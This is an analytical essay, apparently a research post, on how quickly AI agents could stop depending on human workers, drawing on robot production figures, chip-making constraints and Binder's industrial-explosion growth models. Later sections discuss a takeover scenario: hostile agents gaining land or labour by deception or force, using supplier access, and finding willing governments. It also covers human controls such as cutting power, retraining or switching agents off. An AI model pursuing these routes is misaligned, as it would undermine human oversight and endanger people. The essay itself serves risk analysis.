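Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has clearly jumped since then, but sources disagree on how much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a fourth. 李's *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台* (2026) reports a fifth, from China's industry ministry.

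| Who counted | What they counted, January to June 2026 | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese firms | Over 30,000 |
| China's industry ministry | Production in China | Over 40,000 |

Unsold stock can't explain the whole difference, because *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body also put the country's shipments at more than 40,000. The groups counting may define "humanoid" differently. The ministry expects production to pass 100,000 for the whole year.

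Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and by that test the 2026 figures count against him. But most of these robots are not replacing workers. *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住* (程, 2026) cites a Chinese research institute's breakdown of the roughly 22,000 shipped worldwide. More than 60% went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19% worked as guides. About 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing.

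Humanoid robots in factories are getting better at simple, repeated work. Xiaomi uses them to sort parts at its car plant, and Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% by July. At 98%, a robot sorting one part a minute would still fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift. Two of the robots completed a shift of that length in November with no reported malfunctions, but Xiaomi would not say how many parts they sorted.

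Robots have more trouble in less orderly places. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which the Chinese company AgiBot put six humanoid robots to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They handled 1,730 tasks, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one could not stock shelves, and one left the shop after meeting a full rubbish bin that it couldn't get around.

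Makers rarely publish how long their robots run between failures. In October 2026 the American company Figure announced that one of its robots had walked on a treadmill for nine days, but it was only walking in place, and a cable supplied its power, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, warns that a robot can be switched on for many hours while relying on frequent help from human operators. Beijing's city government wants humanoids to average more than 2,000 hours between failures by 2028 (about 83 days of continuous running), with batteries that last four hours and a working life of over five years.

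If robots last five years, a population of ten million, the low end of Cotra's tens of millions of workers, would also need 2 million replacements a year. The world now makes enough reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière nevertheless think that production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that people build and staff the factories.

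Chip plants and power stations have long needed fewer people for routine work. In a modern chip plant, automatic carriers on overhead tracks move wafers between machines. TSMC still has more than 80,000 employees, though many develop new processes or build new plants. A nuclear power station typically employs several hundred people, and a large gas-fired one a few dozen. Lee thinks much of the work people still do in chip plants is fixing machines that go wrong. If so, the remaining work is more like the rubbish bin example from Shanghai than sorting parts at Xiaomi.

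### A simpler way to make chips

An AI population might not need to copy all of today's chip industry, which developed to minimise cost rather than complexity. EUV lithography machines are the hardest part to reproduce. Electron-beam machines, which draw a circuit directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons, are far easier to build and can draw very fine lines. de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, notes that engineers have used electron beams for lithography since the 1970s and that resolution was never the problem. The machines were too slow, and LaPedus explains in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that manufacturers therefore use them for research and specialised products but not for mainstream chips in high volume.

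*Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging* (Zywno, 2016) describes an experimental machine designed to write about one wafer an hour. ASML's fastest immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour. A company selling chips could not compete using machines this slow, but an AI population might only have to replace chips as they wore out. Suppose it runs a million processors, about a sixth of what Nvidia is making in 2026, and each lasts six years. It would need about 167,000 new ones a year. If a wafer yields 30 good processors and has 60 layers to print, the population would need about 330,000 exposures a year. At one exposure an hour, that would take about 38 machines running nonstop, or 76 running half the time. Even at a tenth of that speed, several hundred machines would be enough.

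Slow lithography might therefore be tolerable, but the factory would still need machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, along with pure chemicals and wafers. AI processors also need memory chips. The population could choose older, simpler chips, which would be easier to make but would use more electricity for the same amount of computing. It would also have to finish developing electron-beam machines for mass production, which nobody has yet had a good enough reason to do.

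A more urgent objection is that power and spare parts would run out long before such a factory opened. If everyone died tomorrow, much of the grid would probably fail within days, and a data centre without power can't direct robots to build anything. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post replies that arguments like this leave out obvious partial fixes. One is solar panels, which can work for about thirty years without a grid. A processor that draws 700 watts would need about nine 400-watt panels if they averaged a fifth of their rated output, plus batteries for the night. Robots could collect that many from a few roofs. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 12.5 million panels, so only a small part of the AI population could survive this way at first.

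A small AI population would have plenty of chips. If processors last six years in use and don't age in storage, running a tenth of them at a time would make the supply last sixty years. Robots would be much scarcer. Even by the Chinese ministry's count, the world will have little more than 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, most of them built for shows and research. The agents could strip broken robots for parts, as Russian airlines do with aircraft, but the supply would keep shrinking until they could make new joints and motors. They would probably have to learn to build robot gearboxes decades before they needed to build chips.

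## How AI agents would differ from nations

A government that sets out to replace a foreign supplier already has workers, land and a legal system, but its workers learn slowly and it can't manufacture more of them. AI agents own nothing, but they can copy what they learn, and they could build their own workforce if robots could do every job. The companies that agents depend on also have good reasons of their own to automate the work.

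### Learning a job once

The Soviet tractor plants had to train each machine operator separately, and China sent more than 130 people to Kharkiv for a year to prepare for one factory. Once an AI agent had learned one of those jobs, any number of copies could do it.

Suppose a chip plant has 1,000 different jobs, each taking two years to learn on the machines, and the owner wants ten plants. With people, the owner has to train 10,000 workers and then replace them as they retire. With agents, 1,000 of them learn for two years in the first plant, and copies can run the other nine plants as soon as builders finish them. The first plant takes as long either way. Copying therefore speeds up expansion much more than it speeds up becoming independent of a supplier in the first place.

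Some knowledge would not transfer even then. Lee gives the example of chip workers knowing that one specific machine needs certain settings to avoid a particular problem. A copy sent to another plant would know how to look for the right settings, but not what they were. TSMC took a process it knew thoroughly to Arizona and still lost wafers to impure gas from a local supplier. Copies also share blind spots, so a thousand copies of one agent may all miss the same fault, whereas human engineers' mistakes vary.

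### If every chip worker vanished

Lee imagines that chip workers vanish, and he thinks the rest of humanity would need decades to recover. AI agents might need more or less time, depending on what they had learned before the workers vanished. Cotra and Lee agree that this prior learning matters, and Lee accepts that some AI system might by then hold all the information the others needed.

If companies have already trained agents to do the experts' work, as Cotra expects, losing the experts would matter much less. But companies have the most reason to train agents on work that comes up every day. A fault that appears once in ten years gives agents few examples to learn from, and companies would profit little from training agents to fix it.

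Agents would have to fix such faults by trial and error, and Cotra thinks a capable enough system could do so. Recent measurements give this some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in just under two years. Most of the tasks involve software, however.

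Models did worse on tasks where answers are hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article explains that the training behind recent gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

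Running a chip process is somewhere in between. Agents could tell from the yield whether a change helped, but each wafer takes weeks to make. To improve a process faster than people do, they would have to learn more from each wafer or experiment in more factories.

AI has sped up research most visibly at the AI companies themselves. A METR assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI doing the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

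Even a reliable doubling in AI research would not imply a doubling in a chip plant, where many experiments take weeks. Cotra guesses that chip designers are also trying to use AI wherever they can. Better designs would make each wafer more valuable, but AI agents would still need to know how to manufacture the chips.

### An economy that builds its own workers

No national self-sufficiency drive could manufacture people, whereas AI agents could build robots to do the work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His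 projection came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). However, a robot economy would differ much more from the one in the tables than the 1950 economy did.

Binder's measure is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. An economy with only one product, a machine that makes machines, shows how it works. Suppose the economy has $100 million worth of machines, which make $150 million worth of new ones a year. Production uses up $60 million of this as materials, and another $10 million replaces machines that have worn out. The growth rate is

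g = (150 − 60 − 10) / 100 = 0.8 a year

New machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the economy doubles in 0.693 / 0.8 = 0.87 years, or a little over ten months, and after a year it is 2.2 times its original size. This is the case in Feldman's model where every new machine goes back into the machine-making sector.

Binder does the same for 398 American industries, using figures for 2017. With many industries, the growth rate also depends on the mix of output, because extra steel is useless without the machine tools to shape it. Binder calculates the mix that lets every industry grow at the same maximum rate. In that mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction 19.5%, up from 4.7%. Robots account for 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

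For his central estimate, Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job in production and that no other technology improves. He also assumes that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, and that a robot body costs $30,000. These assumptions give a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling in under 11 months. The table starts from free labour and adds one cost at a time.

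| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 |
| Also twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 |
| Also delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 |
| Also consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 |

An economy growing this fast would soon run short of oil, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of what remains. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would lower the 0.79 to 0.50, and replacing them with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lower it to 0.45, not counting construction delays. Four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so the solar figure is probably too high.

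In a later essay, Binder calls the effect of a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips insignificant. In the original series, however, that increase lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, so the economy takes about 18 months to double, which is still extremely fast by historical standards.

### Why better machines may not help much

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy could otherwise grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shows this with another one-product economy, in which output takes τ years to become working machines. If *a* is the growth rate without any delay, the actual rate *g* satisfies

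g = a × e^(−gτ)

In the invented economy above, *a* is 0.8. A six-month delay lowers *g* to 0.59, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.38. If AI agents designed machines ten times as productive but still waited two years for each factory, their growth rate would rise from 0.38 to only 1.03, which is less than three times as high. If they also cut the wait to six months, it would rise to 2.4.

Part 3 also estimates how much faster the economy could grow if its owners chose production methods to suit cheap robot labour. The owners would not need offices or drivers' cabs, and they could build machines to last a few years instead of thirty. Binder's central range for the growth rate is then 1 to 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months. Some of the best methods for an economy with plenty of robots are old ones that use less capital and more labour. The highest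 growth rate that American methods could support has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with machines and so needed more capital for each ton of steel.

### The first doubling takes years

Today's economy could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates the fastest way to shift production toward these goods without reducing consumption. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, its output first doubles in 2.4 years. With plausible delays and saving, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second roughly two more. The number of robots rises from nearly zero to 20 million in about four years, ignoring construction delays.

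A simpler model in the same part suggests that starting small would cause little delay. Investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated economy, which reinvests all it makes. If they invest 13%, about what the United States now puts into physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, or 130 times less, it doubles in about twelve.

But this model assumes that investors can build any fraction of a factory, even a thousandth. In the United States, 0.1% of output is about $30 billion a year, little more than the price of one leading chip plant. An automated economy of that size could not afford a complete set of industries, so it would have to buy the missing goods from people until it had one.

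### A second estimate of the doubling time

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, makes two rougher estimates of how quickly robots could double in number. The first compares the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturing adds each year with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it uses. At that rate, capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. Running factories day and night under expert AI management might cut this to a year or less.

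The second estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that never stopped and matched the best workers could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then reduce it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

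These results agree with Binder's, but they are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method. They are also less precise than they look, because the main text puts the doubling time at about a year, while the appendix concludes that it is probably "on the order of a few years". The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Using human labor, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

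### Could chips hold everything back?

Chips could hold back Binder's fastest-growing economy if replacing a person takes much more computing than he assumes. Data centres are only 0.5% of that economy's output under his central estimate, in which one server replaces about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, or about $3,300 a worker. But plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, and Binder's pessimistic case assumes only ten times his central estimate. At 100 times, the computing to replace one worker would cost about $330,000, eleven times the price of the robot body.

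Time could be a bigger problem than cost. The input-output tables measure machinery in dollars, and Binder treats the economy as closed, so a Dutch lithography machine counts as a dollar amount of machinery that American industry could make more of. But no American company can make an EUV machine at any price, and China's record suggests that this kind of gap can last decades. Part 3 does allow extra time for bringing new chip plants into service, and it accepts that AI can't eliminate the time it takes to raise yields. Growth might also rely on older chips, which use more electricity but can be made in many more factories.

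### Robots that break down

Lee's objection about repair applies more to the robots than to the factories. The tables record what firms buy, so they include ordinary maintenance of existing machines, but nobody has comparable records for millions of working robots.

Binder's prices imply a minimum lifespan for a robot. If its work is worth $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot has to run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break, to produce as much as it cost. A robot that fails for good before then loses money, and the prototype that Lee describes, which needs repair after a few days, would be viable only if repairs were cheap. Beijing's target of 2,000 hours between failures is twice the minimum. Beyond 1,000 hours, durability matters less in a fast-growing population than in a stable one, because if the number of robots doubles every 11 months, at least half of them are always less than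 11 months old.

### The last task in twenty

Binder assumes full automation, so his results describe what happens after the problem Cotra and Lee disagree about has been solved. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder partly agrees. He writes that the usual forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that those forecasts may be right.

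He also considers what happens if a few tasks are hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. He expects AI would have learned the remaining task by then.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to take such tasks more seriously. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had improved as much as they did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines add little when other tasks still hold production back. Binder's 20-fold growth also requires that the freed workers can do the work. A million former drivers could carry parts for robots, but they would need years of training to service lithography machines.

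An economy can grow 20-fold without becoming self-sufficient. If people still do one essential task in twenty, production stops when they leave, however many robots there are. Those people would probably have more bargaining power than before, because far more output would depend on each of them.

### Starting with nothing

AI agents do not have the Soviet government's powers to seize grain, print money and move workers to new towns. The chips, electricity and buildings they need belong to companies, and they can get land or labour only with people's permission, or by deception or force. Binder's calculation leaves out this difficulty. In his account, investors own the new economy because they paid for the robots, expecting to profit.

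A company that distrusts its AI agents can also retrain them, replace them with another model or switch them off. Suppliers had no such power over nations. An American firm could refuse to sell the Soviet Union a lathe, but it could not change Soviet economic plans.

AI agents already work inside the firms that supply them. China had to recruit former ASML engineers and give them false names to learn how an EUV machine worked. A toolmaker that wanted to cut costs might give its AI agents the drawings, the repair records and control of the machines. If those agents later turned against people, they would already have access that East Germany spent years trying to buy.

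AI agents might also get land and legal protection from a willing government. Binder argues that banning robots in one place would push investment elsewhere, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer. Russia's airlines have tried something similar by looking for new suppliers in countries that have not joined the sanctions.

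The host government's own need for people could shrink at the same time. Binder points out that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that some governments with oil revenue already ignore them. A ruler with robot factories and robot soldiers might have little reason to protect the public by refusing the agents.

### Suppliers that automate themselves

People could respond to a threat from AI agents by cutting off their electricity or refusing to sell them chips. Cutting off electricity would work far faster than any embargo on a nation. A data centre without power stops once its batteries and generator fuel run out. The memory maker YMTC, by comparison, kept producing chips after the United States cut off its supply of American machines. But the agents might have copies in other countries, so whoever controls the electricity there would have to cooperate too.

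In the meantime, companies may remove the dependence for their own reasons. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee doubted that the profit motive would be very strong in chipmaking. Most routine work in a chip plant is probably automated already, so replacing the remaining people would save their salaries but might not make the plant run much faster. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained people is one of the obstacles to building plants outside Taiwan. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable and that companies would try to automate the work.

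The incentive to automate is weaker further down the supply chain. World sales of C4F6, a gas that flash-memory factories can't easily replace, are only about $250 million a year. Even if wages were a fifth of that, full automation would save at most $50 million a year, which may not cover the cost of a specially designed system. Cotra expects general-purpose robots, which could do such jobs. She also suggests that AI companies could take over suppliers that are slow to automate. Without either, the last people AI depends on may work in small, unprofitable businesses rather than in leading chip plants.

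An embargo on AI agents would also need competitors to limit automation together. A chipmaker that kept people in essential jobs as a safeguard would pay for it alone if its rivals automated. Similarly, if automation made economies double every year, a country that started two years late would have a quarter of its rival's output.

### How long people would still be needed

National self-sufficiency drives ended one layer of dependence at a time, over many years. AI's dependence could end more suddenly because agents can be copied. China's toolmakers have to win over one factory after another, but copies of an agent that had mastered a repair job could take over that job in every plant with suitable robots. The number of human experts AI needed might hardly change for years and then fall within months. Governments that waited for that fall would have little time to react.

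The need to build robots would delay AI's independence from human workers. In Binder's model, producing 20 million robots takes about four years, even if AI could do every physical job tomorrow. That may be more robots than necessary, because Lee thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people to sustain it, and a robot that works day and night puts in about four times the hours of a full-time worker. With construction delays, AI would probably still need many people for at least two or three years after the last technical problem was solved.

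AI's need for people may grow before it disappears. Binder expects that human workers could crowd into factories during the investment boom because there would not yet be enough robots. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by using cameras and sensors to direct human workers. These workers would have steady jobs and perhaps good pay, but if AI supplied all the expertise, they would be much easier to replace than today's chip engineers.

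Unlike nations, AI agents have no land or legal rights, which could keep them under human control even after AI stopped needing human labour. A company could still own a fully automated factory and decide what it made. This control would come from law and the ability to switch machines off. It would not give the agents a reason to keep people alive, as physical dependence does.

Suppliers automating their own work is the difference most likely to shorten AI agents' dependence on them, because it can happen without hostile agents or a plan. When the dependence ends still depends mainly on how soon AI can do the hardest tasks. On Cotra's ten-year view, the few years needed to build robots are a large part of the time people have left to prepare. On Lee's fifty-year view, companies would probably have built the robots long before AI could do the last jobs, so the construction time would make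 little difference.
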